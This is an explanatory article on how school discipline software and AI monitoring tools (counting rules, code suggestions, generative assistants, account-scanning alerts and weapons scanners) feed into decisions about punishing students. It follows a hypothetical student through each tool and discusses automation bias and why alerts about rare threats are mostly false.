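# Automated disciplinary recommendations in schools and teacher judgement as a safeguard

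## How a school disciplinary decision is made and where software enters

Automated disciplinary recommendations come from school software that proposes, ranks or assigns responses to a student's alleged misconduct. Schools call these responses consequences, and they range from a warning to expulsion. Some of this software is simple, such as a scheduled program that counts late arrivals and creates a detention. Newer products use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to write up an incident, name the offence or draft a behaviour intervention plan, which sets out strategies and supports for a student whose behaviour disrupts learning. Other products monitor cameras or school accounts and alert staff when a student may have broken a rule or may pose a danger.

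Any of these products can be wrong about a child, and the usual reply is that a person makes the final decision. *How AI Supports Student Behavior in Schools*, an article on the trade site edCircuit, lists "Humans decide" as its first safeguard. Education Copilot promises teachers, on the page for its *Behavior Intervention Plan Generator for Teachers and Case Managers*, that "you stay in control" and that their team will review and finalize the draft. This arrangement is usually called a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review the software's output before it takes effect. The term doesn't specify who that person is or what they know about the incident when they decide.

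### From the incident to the record

Suppose a thirteen-year-old refuses to put his phone away and swears at the teacher who told him to. What happens next varies by district, and the rules described here are all American.

The teacher first decides whether to handle a student's behaviour in the classroom or write an office referral, a written report that sends the matter to an administrator for a decision. In VTSS's *Sample Behavior Response Flowchart*, a model from a Virginia programme that supports schools, the teacher handles minor behaviour by reminding, reteaching, talking privately and phoning home, and writes a referral only for major behaviour. Oakland Mills Middle School's *Discipline Procedure Flow Chart* adds a rule that the matter goes to the office after three minor reports of similar behaviour.

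Software can enter the disciplinary process before a teacher does. If a monitoring product detects an apparent threat in a student's message, a case may open without any adult having seen the conduct.

Most of a referral form is factual, but some fields call for judgement. PBISApps' *SWIS Referral Form Compatibility Checklist*, written for schools that log referrals in the SWIS database, has fields for the student, the grade, the referring staff member, the date, time and place, the problem behaviour, the others involved, the actions taken and the student's "perceived motivation". PBISApps changed that last label from "possible motivation" so that the person filling in the form could admit to making a best guess. The problem behaviour can also be a guess, since whether the boy with the phone was defiant, disrespectful or just embarrassed in front of his friends depends on who is looking.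 Defiance is therefore a subjective offence, meaning that its existence depends on an adult's interpretation. One school's *Discipline Guide* sensibly tells staff to describe how the student was insubordinate instead of writing that he was.

Some products now describe the incident on the teacher's behalf. Staff who use OpenEduCat's Incident Report Generator enter the names and the part each person played (perpetrator, target, bystander, witness), and the AI writes a formal narrative in neutral language, free of speculation. This may be an improvement on what an angry teacher would write, but staff label someone a perpetrator before anyone has investigated, and a narrative without a teacher's "I think" or "it looked like" reads like a finding. An administrator needs those phrases to judge how far to trust the account.

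Next, somebody has to classify the offence by giving it a code. Focus, which sells student-records software, has automated part of this step. Its *Dynamic Discipline Code Suggestions using AI* explains that the software sends the referral's description to ChatGPT, which returns up to three suggested codes. The user can click one to fill in the field.

Choosing an offence code, or accepting a suggested one, often settles much of the punishment, because many districts tie each code to a discipline matrix, a table that matches each offence, and each repetition of it, to a range of consequences. Pines Charter's *Discipline Matrix* has four versions for different grade levels and separates first offences from later ones. Baltimore City Public Schools' *Student Code of Conduct* (2026) assigns every behaviour to one or more of five levels of response, and staff can generally use only the levels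 listed for that behaviour. In California the code can also determine whether suspension is lawful. According to the California Department of Education's *School Discipline Information and Resources*, state law now bars schools from suspending a student in any grade for wilful defiance, although a teacher may still suspend the student from class. A California school therefore couldn't suspend the boy if it coded his outburst as defiance, but it may be able to if it coded the outburst as a threat.

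The school then investigates. Under Howard County Public School System's *Policy 9200 Implementation Procedures*, in force in that Maryland district since July 2025, an employee looks into the allegation. The student can give a statement, and has the right to contact a parent first and to ask for a trusted adult to be present. If the incident happened on a bus, the administrator reviews any video. In San Francisco, SFUSD's *6.3.4 Suspension Due Process* has the principal hold an informal conference before suspending anyone, where the student learns of the evidence and gives their own version. The right to be heard also has a separate legal basis. During the investigation, the school can learn facts that no software had. It might learn, for example, that a student was reading a message from a hospital.

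San Francisco allows an administrator to suspend a student before the conference if the administrator judges that there is a clear and present danger to life, safety or health. The conference must then take place within two school days, or later if the student cannot attend. An alert about a possible threat could lead an administrator to make that judgement, so a false alarm, meaning an alert about something the student neither did nor was about to do, could remove a student from school before anyone has heard his side.

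If the administrator finds a violation, they choose a consequence. Baltimore's staff must first consider the student's motivation, past discipline record, disability status and any personal circumstances that may have made the behaviour worse. Software can influence this choice in several ways, some of them hard to notice. A program may *predict* how likely a student is to misbehave again or become dangerous, and its score then affects how the administrator interprets the present incident. The layout of a screen can have a similar effect by making the past record more prominent than the other considerations. PAEC's *Referrals*, a guide to Focus from a Florida consortium of school districts, shows a referral screen with the student's total days of discipline for the year at the top, above the reporter's account of what happened.

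Software can also recommend actions. The mildest form is a short menu of options. According to Focus' administrators' manual, *Discipline*, a chosen code may bring up a few predetermined actions. A more open-ended form is used by the intervention team of Tashner, a school staff member interviewed by Education Week (2026). The team asks a custom AI assistant for ideas at the start of its discussions. "You just edit what you get," he said. This is an especially favourable setting for such a tool, because the team talks the ideas over and is planning support for students, not punishment.

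In the most automated cases, software can assign the consequence itself. Focus has a scheduled job called "Attendance Thresholds" that creates detentions once a student's recorded late arrivals reach a set number. A person chose that number, but nobody considers the individual student before the detention appears on the list.

Who decides also depends on how severe the consequence is. The most severe consequences are forms of exclusionary discipline, which removes a student from class or school, mainly by suspension or expulsion. A Howard County principal can suspend a student for up to ten school days. For a longer removal, the principal imposes the ten days and sends a written recommendation to the superintendent or a designee, who conducts a new investigation and meets with the family. The family can then appeal to the school board. When a student with a disability faces removal for more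 than ten days, a team that includes the parent must also decide whether the disability caused the conduct.

Schools then *notify* the family, and they routinely automate this step. Howard County gives its staff one school day after the investigation ends to inform parents, and a suspension letter must state the behaviour, the reason, the length and how to appeal. In Focus, an administrator can link a letter to a code, so that saving the referral opens the letter ready to send. The software also changes the student's attendance record for the days of suspension, and the classroom teacher cannot edit the entry. Parents whose districts use WSIPC's *Discipline Referrals* (2025) can see the incident and the consequence online.

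After the letter is sent, the record of the case is used in the next one. Howard County keeps office disciplinary reports in the student's cumulative file and leaves out reports of lesser incidents. Data from both kinds of report go into the district's records system, so a program that reads the database can draw on more than a person who opens the file. Focus offers a printable referral log, mainly for official meetings and court hearings. The log can include referrals that no administrator has marked as reviewed or that an administrator closed without action, so accusations that nobody upheld can appear alongside those that were upheld. If the boy with the phone got the wrong code in October, the error will be part of his discipline record in March.

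### Which human is in the loop

The classroom teacher, whose judgement is supposed to be the safeguard, has no vote in most of this. The staff *Discipline Guide* warns, "Once you send an office referral, the consequences are out of your hands." Focus divides the work the same way. According to PAEC, the teacher's view typically has fields for what happened, the administrator's view adds the action taken, and the teacher can no longer edit the referral once the administrator has finished with it. California requires an administrator who receives a referral for defiance to tell the referring employee within five business days what was done, or why nothing was, a rule that would hardly be necessary if teachers made the decision.

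Teachers and other staff sometimes decide the consequence themselves. A San Francisco teacher may suspend a student from her own class for that day and the next, and PBISApps renamed its "Administrative Decision" field "Action Taken" because staff members sometimes decide the consequence on the spot. But for suspension from school, the reviewer (the educator who accepts, changes or rejects what the software produced) is usually an assistant principal or principal who was not in the room. The first person to look at an alert may be even further removed from the classroom, either a member of a district safety team or an employee of the monitoring company who has never met the student.

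Schools tend to separate knowledge of the student from authority over the outcome, and the claim that teacher judgement will catch the software's mistakes conflates the two. The teacher saw the student's face and knows what his week has been like, but the administrator who can suspend him works from a document. If software wrote the narrative, suggested the code and supplied the menu of actions, an administrator who doesn't talk to people is only checking the software's output against its own account of events.

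The separation can also help, since an administrator who was not sworn at may be calmer. Racial disparities in suspension suggest that educators have made mistakes when deciding without software. An administrator can resist a bad referral in Focus by sending it back to the teacher with a comment or closing it without assigning a consequence. Rejecting or changing a software recommendation is called an override, and human review can't work as a safeguard if reviewers never override recommendations when they should.

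An administrator in Focus finalizes a referral by ticking a box labelled "Reviewed by Administrator", which the manual says means the same as "Processed". The tick clears the item from the administrator's list of alerts. It shows that someone closed the case, but not whether that person read the student's statement or doubted the code.

### Automation bias, anchoring and justified trust

Even a reviewer with both knowledge and authority may accept wrong output because of automation bias, the tendency to give automated output more weight than the evidence for it warrants. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes people favouring a system's recommendation over their own judgement even when better, contradictory information is available. Researchers first studied the problem in aviation. In *Automation*, Skitka, a psychologist who worked on it for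 NASA, gives the plainest account of the errors it causes.

A commission error happens when a person acts on wrong output. Skitka's definition covers both people who never check the output against other sources and people who follow it despite seeing signs that it is wrong. Schools need different safeguards for these two cases. An administrator who suspends a student because of an alert, without watching the video, needs a procedure that makes him watch it. More evidence won't help an administrator who watches the video, sees little in it, and suspends the student anyway because the system flagged them.

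Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, give an example from outside education that involves accusations of wrongdoing. A faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office, which did not use AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. There were many humans in the loop, but the people in charge accepted the system's figures over substantial contrary evidence, even though this meant believing that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft and fraud.

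An omission error happens when a person misses something because the software did not report it. For example, staff may overlook bullying that the monitoring product did not flag. Omissions can also lead to wrong punishments. If a generated summary leaves out that another student grabbed the phone first, or the referral screen doesn't show a student's disability, the administrator may never think to ask about it. People also overlook things without software, so a missed fact counts against the software only if reviewers would have been more likely to notice it on their own.

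Anchoring differs from deference to software, though the two often occur together. A number or proposal seen first pulls later judgement towards it, whoever made the proposal. If the teacher writes "he deserves five days", the administrator may settle on four where he would otherwise have given one. Software that proposes five days can have the same effect, even on an administrator who thinks little of software. His decision would be logged as an override and counted as independent judgement, even though the student is out of school for three days longer than he would otherwise have been. A natural remedy is to ask the reviewer to commit to a view before seeing the proposal, but this does less for a reviewer who will drop his own view as soon as the software recommends something else.

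A reviewer can agree with software without being biased. Skitka grants that automated aids are generally accurate and sees the problem as indiscriminate reliance on them. Romeo and Conti call reliance appropriate when people rely on a system where it is right and don't where it is wrong, and they count needless distrust as a failure too. An administrator who accepts 98 of 100 recommendations may not be checking them, or the software may have been right 98 times. Telling which is true requires knowing which recommendations were wrong and what the administrator did with them, not just the acceptance rate.

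Whether an alert is wrong is fairly clear, since the student either wrote the message or did not, but it is harder to say when a consequence is wrong. Software can follow the discipline matrix exactly and still recommend something unjust, because the data often omit the circumstances that Baltimore tells its staff to weigh. This is the best argument for keeping a person in the decision, but it holds only if that person knows the circumstances and takes them into account.

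As one would expect, Kahn and colleagues conclude that a human in the loop "cannot prevent all accidents or errors". A school faces the harder question of what must be true of the software, the reviewer and the procedure connecting them for human review to prevent wrong punishments.

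## Software that assigns or suggests a consequence

Some school software assigns a consequence by counting offences, some suggests one based on an administrator's earlier cases, and some writes advice based on what a member of staff types in. A school considering one of these products needs to know what information it uses, how it produces its output, and when a person can step in. The makers' manuals cover most of this, and following one student through them makes the differences easier to see.

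The boy with the phone could be a student called Owen, whose mother has been in hospital for two weeks. In the mornings he takes his little sister to her school before going to his own. He has told nobody. On Tuesday he is late for the fourth time this semester. On Thursday he swears at the teacher who tells him to put his phone away, and she writes a referral.

### Rules that count offences

Minga makes an app in which schools record behaviour, issue hall passes and check students in. Minga's *Create a Progressive Discipline Framework with Automated Consequences* explains how to turn a written discipline policy into rules. Someone with the right permissions creates each consequence, gives it a type such as detention or referral, and decides whether it notifies parents or administrators. They then choose a behaviour to count and set the number that triggers each consequence. They can also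 schedule the count to reset, such as every semester. The software then assigns the consequence whenever a student's count reaches the set number.

Schools can start from a policy the vendor supplies. Minga has a default policy for late arrivals, which stays off until an account "Owner" enables it, and its *Tardy Management Setup Guide* gives a different policy as an example.

| Late arrivals | Default policy | Example in the setup guide |
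|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warning | Warning |
| 2 | | Warning |
| 3 | | Lunch detention |
| 4 | Lunch detention | |
| 5 | | After-school detention |
| 7 | Saturday school | |
| 8 | In-school suspension | |
| 9 | Referral to an administrator | |
| 10 | | Parent referral |

Owen gets a lunch detention for his fourth late arrival under the default policy. Under the example policy, he would get a detention for his third and no consequence for his fourth.

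When Owen arrives late on Tuesday, a member of staff scans his ID, or he scans it himself at a kiosk. That one scan records the late arrival, issues a pass for him to show his teacher, and triggers any consequence that is due. If the school has turned on parent notifications, his mother, who is in hospital, also gets a message about it.

Minga warns schools in the guide that its software "will enforce whatever rules you configure", so the human judgement happens when somebody writes the rule. Whoever decided, perhaps in August, that a fourth late arrival deserves a lunch detention was deciding about late students in general and couldn't have known about Owen's mother. The woman holding the scanner on Tuesday doesn't decide the punishment. She could let Owen through without a scan, but Minga recommends that teachers turn away late students who have no pass, so his teacher would only send him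 back to her.

The default policy also has its last two steps in a strange order. The software assigns in-school suspension, which keeps a student out of class, at the eighth late arrival, but doesn't refer the student to an administrator until the ninth. An administrator would probably hear about the suspension, since a school can turn on notifications and staff have to mark it as completed, but only after the software has assigned it.

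Minga also offers a slower method, in which teachers mark late arrivals in the school's ordinary records system and an administrator uploads the list to Minga at the end of the day. The administrator has a chance to read the names before Minga assigns the consequences. Minga lists the delay as a drawback, and its upload instructions are to click "Select All" and then "Add".

If somebody later learns why Owen was late, they have to undo what the software did. According to Minga, a teacher who records a behaviour by mistake can't remove it and must ask a behaviour manager or administrator to do so. Minga's *How to Update Student Counters to the Correct Step* explains how those managers can set a student's count back so that his next late arrival doesn't trigger the next step. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and a student who has told nobody about his mother is unlikely to complain.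 His detention may also have a due date, and Minga's *Escalate Overdue Consequences or Assign Additional Consequences Automatically* describes a setting that replaces a missed consequence with a more severe one. If Owen spends Friday's lunch on the phone to the hospital, his lunch detention could become an after-school detention, when he is supposed to collect his sister.

SchoolMint Hero, a competing product, works in much the same way. SchoolMint's *How to Create a Behavior Code with a Progressive Matrix* explains how a school lists the consequences for an offence in order and picks a final one to repeat for students who have reached the end of the list. The software counts a student's entries and assigns the next consequence. Larger systems have similar features. Skyward's *Configuring Tardy Kiosk Thresholds* explains how a school can attach disciplinary action to a number of late arrivals.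 In Blackbaud's *Conduct Infraction Thresholds*, a student who reaches a set number of infractions receives another infraction, with its own consequence, solely for having accumulated the others.

Focus, the records system mentioned earlier, offers more detailed rules. Focus School Software's *Tardy Tracking & Check In/Check Out System* lets a school count late arrivals across all classes or class by class, over a year, semester, quarter or custom number of days. Either count would catch Owen, who is always late to first period, but a class-by-class count would miss a student who was late once to each of four classes.

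The school also chooses which attendance codes count, and this is the only way the rule can allow for an excuse. If the school has a code for excused lateness and doesn't count it, a receptionist who knows about the hospital can use that code, and Owen's count stays at three. She has to know before she taps "Finalize", because a slip showing the detention then prints and Focus notifies his parents.

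The manual first describes the number that triggers a rule as one a student has to exceed, and then as one a student has to reach. Its example, a referral after the third late arrival and every third one after that, fits the second reading. A school should test a rule on a made-up student before turning it on, because the difference determines whether Owen gets his detention for the fourth late arrival or the fifth.

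If a school selects "Process Referral Automatically" in Focus, the software ticks the "Reviewed by Administrator" box on the new referral without alerting any administrator. Owen's record would then show that an administrator had reviewed his case when none had heard of it, and an audit that measured human review by counting ticks would include his. Focus does limit automatic assignment to actions that the school has labelled as detentions, which keeps the stakes low if the school uses the label honestly. For an ordinary referral, Focus lets the administrator save the report, investigate, and enter the action later. If she sends the referral back, it doesn't count against the student until the teacher resubmits it.

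Minga and Hero let schools choose which behaviour triggers the rule, so schools can count swearing too. A Hero guide pairs progressive consequences with "low level and common discipline codes", which could easily include swearing. Suppose Owen has one earlier entry, which a supervisor recorded in October when he dropped his lunch tray and swore. Thursday's outburst is then his second offence, and the software assigns the consequence the school listed second.

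Lateness can be checked against a clock, but a student's count for swearing depends on who heard it and whether they wrote it down. *What Does and Doesn't Work* (Skiba, Bookser and Jordan, 2026), a briefing paper for a coalition on school discipline, describes significant inconsistency between classrooms, schools and districts, and reports that teachers who manage classrooms well rely less on exclusionary discipline. Two students who swear equally often can therefore have quite different counts, and a rule based on those counts will treat them as if they had behaved differently.

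### Suggestions from past cases

The Principal Center, a company that trains school leaders, makes an app called Resolve for administrators who handle discipline. The company's *Discipline Decisions You Can Defend* describes how an assistant principal uses it. She opens an incident, types her notes, labels each person's role and takes statements, which the app can transcribe from a recording. She then chooses the violation, and Resolve suggests a range of levels from the school's discipline matrix. The app comes with a starter matrix of 16 categories of behaviour and five levels. The school can edit this matrix or photograph the district's own for the app to copy. When the assistant principal picks a level, Resolve drafts the matching consequence, and she edits it and writes down her reasons.

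Resolve doesn't assign or send anything by itself, so she can change her mind until Owen hears the result. That puts her in a much better position than the woman with the scanner.

Resolve suggests a low level for a first offence and a higher one for repeat offences, but never a level below the highest the student has already received for that behaviour. Suppose that on a bad afternoon in October, the assistant principal gave Owen level 3 for swearing when the matrix suggested level 1. If he swears again, the matrix alone would suggest level 2, but Resolve will suggest at least level 3. If she accepts that, her two decisions will look consistent, which will make the October mistake harder to see.

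Earlier leniency has less effect. If she had given Owen level 1 in October, the matrix would still move him up a step for a second offence. Her leniency towards *other* students can affect what he gets, because Resolve shows her how she has handled the same behaviour before. She may let Owen off with a talk if she did that for three others, or feel obliged to be hard on him if she was hard on them. Each account is private, so she sees only her own cases, and two assistant principals in the same building could each be consistent and still punish the same offence differently.

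The Principal Center's descriptions of how Resolve suggests a level don't quite match. In a shorter advertisement, the company claims that the level is based on how the administrator treated other students. In the fuller description, the level comes from the matrix and the student's own record, and the other cases appear next to it. A buyer should ask which is right, because past severity towards other students changes the suggested level in the first version but can influence only the user's judgement in the second.

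For a student like Owen, the most useful part of Resolve is probably the investigation. The app can compare the statements and point out where two people disagree. The assistant principal can then ask about the disagreement, and the hospital might come up in a good conversation. From the company's description, though, that wouldn't change the level the app suggests. The school can add notes on mitigating factors to each behaviour in the matrix, but the assistant principal has to apply them herself.

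An administrator may stay within the range Resolve suggests even when she doubts it. The Principal Center sells Resolve on the promise of decisions that an administrator can defend to a parent or a hearing officer. She can defend a decision within the range by pointing to the suggestion, but she has to explain a more lenient one.

### Assistants that write from a description

A generative assistant has no access to a student's record unless somebody supplies it. It writes from the user's description and any documents the school has loaded.

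In *How a School Uses AI to Address Student Behavior Problems*, Langreo (2026) interviewed Ben Tashner, the associate principal of Holmen Middle School in Wisconsin, whose intervention team was described earlier. The school has about 900 students and one behaviour interventionist. The district's student services director built the team's assistant with Gemini, Google's AI model, and gave it the district's playbook for teaching social and emotional skills. Under the playbook, staff get a student to agree to work on a skill, practise it with him one to one, and then help him use it where the trouble happens.

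Tashner's example is an eighth-grader who keeps throwing food at lunch after eight conversations and a lunch detention. Tashner asks Gemini for next steps, skills to work on and ways to start the conversation. Staff might, for instance, tell the student that he enjoys his friends' reaction and ask how he could get their attention without throwing food.

This suggestion depends on the student throwing food for attention. If staff entered that explanation, the assistant built on their guess. If the assistant inferred it from a description of the food-throwing, someone needs to check it with the student before the suggestion becomes the plan.

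Suppose a team like Tashner's takes up Owen's case. If they type that an eighth-grader is often late and swears at teachers who tell him to put his phone away, the software will probably suggest ways to manage frustration and get to school on time. If they add that his mother is in hospital and he is waiting for news, it is more likely to suggest that he check his messages at agreed times in the office. Both plans might be sensible given what the team typed, but only the second would help Owen.

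Holmen's staff enter only general descriptions, with no identifying information. This protects students' privacy and leaves out the student's name, which researchers vary when they test tools such as MagicSchool and Gemini for unequal treatment. But a team that is nervous about privacy might also leave out the hospital.

In Holmen, any member of the team can supply a missing fact, but a teacher using the same tool alone in the evening has no such help. Tashner believes the assistant has identified gaps in students' skills that his team might have missed, and that families recognised those gaps. This is one user's impression, and he gives no figures on whether behaviour improved. He says the staff are still working out the experiment, and he worries that an assistant so closely tied to the playbook will eventually give the same answers every time.

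Some independent evidence exists on the quality of such advice. In *Leveraging ChatGPT in K-12 School Discipline* (2025), two professors of educational administration and two high school teachers rated ChatGPT 3.5's responses to ten short, invented referrals. The average ratings ranged from 4.2 to 4.8 out of 5. Far better models have since replaced ChatGPT 3.5. The raters also judged only the text, so the study can't show what happens when a school follows the advice.

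The paper did find that ChatGPT frequently advised hearing the student's side before choosing a consequence, which a counting rule can't do. An assistant that receives a two-line referral can suggest finding out whether anything is wrong at home, but a person still has to ask the student.

The teacher's wording also affects the offence codes that software suggests. If the school allows it, Focus suggests codes to the teacher when she pauses while typing. It also suggests codes to the administrator who opens the referral, based on the same description. Both people are therefore checking the code against the teacher's account. If she wrote that Owen "became threatening", where a colleague would have written that he swore at her, both sets of suggestions start from the word "threatening".

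### Consistency and missing facts

The makers' case for automation is better than Owen's story suggests. Minga's *Why School Discipline Breaks Down (And How Automation Restores Accountability)* argues that schools are good at handing out consequences but bad at following them through. For example, two students get the same detention for the same behaviour, but one never serves it because nobody passed on the updated list. Minga's software books students into the next session with room, tracks attendance, and can trigger the next step if a student doesn't turn up.

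A booking system is a sensible remedy for this unfairness, but a school can have one without automatic punishment. Resolve also tracks missed detentions, and it lets the administrator choose whether to reschedule or escalate.

The bigger promise is consistency. Minga's *Automate Student Discipline & Referrals* advertises the automatic assignment of detentions and suspensions, and claims that ending manual assignment will "ensure consistency and avoid bias". Focus School Software's *Discipline & Positive Behaviors* promises "consistent and unbiased consequences for all behaviors". This promise has some merit because, given the inconsistency that Skiba and colleagues describe, a rule could protect a student from a teacher who dislikes him and would punish him for behavior she tolerates in others.

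However, a rule can remove bias only from the step that turns a count of incidents into a consequence, not from teachers' decisions about whose swearing to record. It is also consistent in a narrow sense, since it treats a student who arrived late four times because he overslept the same as one who arrived late four times after taking his sister to school. Many people would call that inconsistent because the two students did different things.

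The evidence that automation improves behaviour comes from the companies that sell it. SchoolMint's *Transform Student Behavior Management and Attendance Tracking* quotes an assistant principal who credits Hero with cutting the number of late students by 85 per cent within a year. SchoolMint also reports that monthly referrals fell by 34 per cent in Cicero School District No. 99. Minga reports that Golden Valley High logged more than 7,400 consequences in a year, which shows that the school used the software heavily.

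SchoolMint chose which customers to feature, and it gives no figures for similar schools that didn't buy Hero. A fall in recorded late arrivals may also mean that staff scanned fewer students. None of these companies cites an independent evaluation of whether automatic consequences reduce misconduct or make discipline fairer.

SchoolMint's page also quotes a teacher who is glad that the arguing while staff wrote out late slips has ended: "Now it's done before they can even say anything". Most of what students say at that moment is probably excuses, but it was also when Owen might have mentioned the hospital. In Minga, a teacher selects a behaviour and a student and can add a note, but the note goes to the student, and the rule uses only the count.

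A discipline matrix on paper can look almost identical to Minga's table, but Pines Charter allows administrators to depart from its matrix when they find mitigating or aggravating circumstances. An administrator using the paper version has to look up the consequence, and she can ask whether the student deserves it before she imposes it. When software applies the same table, it assigns the consequence before anyone considers that question. Exceptions are still possible, but Owen gets one only if someone with the right permissions finds out about his case in time and reverses the consequence.

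Paper systems can also be applied unevenly. Pines Charter leaves departures to the administrator's "sole discretion", and a principal may find mitigating circumstances more readily for a family he knows. Resolve may improve on this because it asks for written reasons, which someone could later compare across students.

The Principal Center argues that every school must have a discipline matrix, but it also wants administrators to be able to make exceptions for mitigating circumstances. It criticises zero-tolerance policies for applying consequences without regard to context or intent, citing a Florida high school that expelled a student in 1999 for bringing in nail clippers with a two-inch file. By that definition, assigning consequences automatically from a count of incidents is also a zero-tolerance policy, though usually a much milder one.

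This matters less when the consequence is mild. If Owen is given a lunch detention by mistake, he loses one lunch break. If he has a chance to explain before he serves it, a school might reasonably accept a few such mistakes to avoid arguing with every late student. The school can also catch some mistakes in advance. Minga recommends a four-week introduction, with no consequences in the second week and only messages to parents in the third. Staff could use those two weeks to ask students who are about to reach a threshold why they keep being late.

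A mistaken in-school suspension makes Owen miss class. A school that likes Minga's default policy could keep the detention at four late arrivals and replace the suspension at eight with the referral that now comes at nine. Owen's case would then reach an administrator before any suspension.

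## Alerts, detectors and risk scores that start a disciplinary case

Owen could also end up in the office because of software that doesn't propose a consequence. Suppose that on Tuesday night, annoyed about his detention, he tells a friend in his school account's chat that he could burn the school down. Monitoring software flags the sentence, and the next morning an assistant principal finds an alert with Owen's name and what he wrote.

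The alert reaches the administrator as an accusation against a particular child, Owen. She could close it, but if he meant what he wrote, people would later ask why she had. Calling him in takes twenty minutes, so almost any administrator would do it. In San Francisco, she could even suspend him before talking to him if she thought he was dangerous enough.

A false alert can lead to a real offence if the student reacts badly to being questioned. A boy who has slept badly may well swear at an adult who asks whether he plans to burn down the school, and he may be punished for that even if she believes his answer. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), a survey report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, treats students who got in trouble for how they reacted when an adult confronted them about something that monitoring had found as a separate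 category.

Other software can start a case in much the same way. Some products scan camera footage for weapons, some estimate whether AI wrote an essay, and some use school records to predict which students will drop out or become violent.

### Monitoring of student accounts

Thousands of American school districts use programs such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert, which scan what students write on school accounts and devices for signs that they might hurt themselves or others. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes what happened to a thirteen-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee in August 2023.

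A student's friends had been teasing her about her tan and calling her "Mexican", though she isn't. When one of them asked in an online chat what she was doing on Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". The chat was tied to her school email, which was monitored by Gaggle's software, and her message triggered it. Police arrested her that same morning. According to her family, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, she spent the night in a cell, and her parents couldn't speak to her until the next day. A court then put her under house arrest for eight weeks, required a psychological evaluation and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days.

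The software correctly identified a sentence she had written, but somebody still had to work out whether she meant it. Lurye doesn't report who at the school read the alert or whether that person knew about the teasing. A state law passed that year required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which probably discouraged staff from taking time to decide. Her mother calls the comment wrong and stupid, but says the context showed that it wasn't a threat.

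Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, replied that the school hadn't used the product as intended. He said its purpose is to find early warning signs so that schools can step in before the police do, and he wished the school had treated the message as "a teachable moment". He fairly describes how a school ought to respond, but a company that sells alerts in a state with a mandatory reporting law should expect some of them to reach the police.

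It is harder to establish how often monitoring leads to discipline. In Laird and colleagues' survey of about 800 teachers and 1,000 students for the 2024–25 school year, 89 per cent of teachers and 87 per cent of students said that their school monitors students' activity online, compared with only half of parents. The researchers asked the 716 teachers and 888 students at monitored schools whether a student there had got in trouble for something the software detected or for reacting badly, or had been contacted by the police or immigration enforcement. The share who said yes ranged from 6 to 51 per cent across these outcomes, the two groups and two school years. Most of the figures had levelled off or fallen slightly since the year before.

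These percentages show how widely such cases occur but not how many students they involve, because a teacher who knows of one student in trouble counts the same as a teacher who knows of twenty. The survey also can't show how many of the students had done what the software reported.

A school needs its own records to work out how often alerts are false, because the companies don't disclose their false alarm rates. The Associated Press obtained records from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle sent the school district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, and over 200 were false alarms about homework. One student, Natasha Torkzaban, said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

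Staff called photography students at her school to the principal's office because Gaggle had apparently detected nudity in their pictures. The software had already automatically deleted the pictures from their school accounts. Some students had copies on their own devices and could show that the alert was wrong, but a student without a copy would have had to ask the principal to believe her. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts. Torkzaban and other students sued over the monitoring, and according to the Lawrence Journal-World, they have since filed an amended complaint alleging that the surveillance continues with a new vendor.

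Officials in Lawrence also say that the technology has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If they are right, it may have saved some students' lives, which would far outweigh a few hundred pointless alerts about homework. Lightspeed's chief of staff, Amy Bennett, similarly says that the software helps understaffed schools to be "proactive rather than punitive".

Some educators see a use for the false alarms. Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* reports that nearly 2,200 students in the Vancouver, Washington, district, about a tenth of its enrolment, were the subject of a Gaggle alert within a year. Chele Pierce, a high school counsellor there, said that an alert lets her meet a student she may not know and build a relationship. This is plausible when the student meets a counsellor, but Bryn, a sophomore in the same district,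 was called to the principal's office after writing a short story with a mildly violent scene. She said she was glad the school was being safe but thought it could be "a bit much".

The benefit also depends on what the adults do after the meeting. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of those children may have been in great danger, but Sam Boyd, a lawyer with the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember the involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging.

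The safety case for alerts is strongest for suicide, because a conversation with a counsellor may save a life and does little harm if the alert is wrong. That doesn't justify sending the same alert to the person who hands out suspensions.

### Why most alerts about rare threats are false

Even good software will produce mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose students send 100,000 messages, of which 100 are real threats. The software catches 90 per cent of the threats and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other messages. It produces 90 true alerts and, from the 99,900 harmless messages, 999 false alarms. Only about 8 per cent of the 1,089 alerts are true.

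The software classifies 98,991 of the 100,000 messages correctly, so a salesman could honestly call it 99 per cent accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99.9 per cent. A buyer should instead ask what share of alerts are true and how that share was calculated. Changing one assumption at a time shows what the share depends on.

| Assumption | True alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are true |
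|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Software catches every threat | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| Software wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Only 10 of the messages are real threats | 9 | 1,000 | 1% |

Catching the remaining ten threats would barely change the share of alerts that are true, although it would matter a great deal to the people those ten students were going to hurt. Cutting false alerts to a tenth of their current number would raise that share much more, but an alert would still be slightly more likely to be false than true.

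These alerts are still worth reading, because a flagged message has about a one in twelve chance of being a threat, compared with one in a thousand for messages overall. The school therefore has good reason to find out more about Owen, but the alert alone is very weak grounds for suspending him.

According to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, Evolv walk-through scanners in 27 Baltimore city high schools process 14,000 entries each morning, and roughly 30 per cent trigger an alert. That makes about 4,200 alerts a morning, nearly all for things like laptops and drink containers. School officials said the scanners found no weapons in one school year and had found one BB gun by the time of a hearing in the next.

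The district's chief of staff thinks the scanners deter students from bringing weapons. They may, but finding no weapons could also mean that few students were bringing any or that the scanners missed some. A city councilman pointed out at the hearing that the Federal Trade Commission had accused Evolv of missing weapons in schools while flagging harmless items.

A school can perhaps accept 4,200 alerts a morning if each one only makes someone glance into a bag, but the same share of false alarms would be intolerable if armed police responded to each one.

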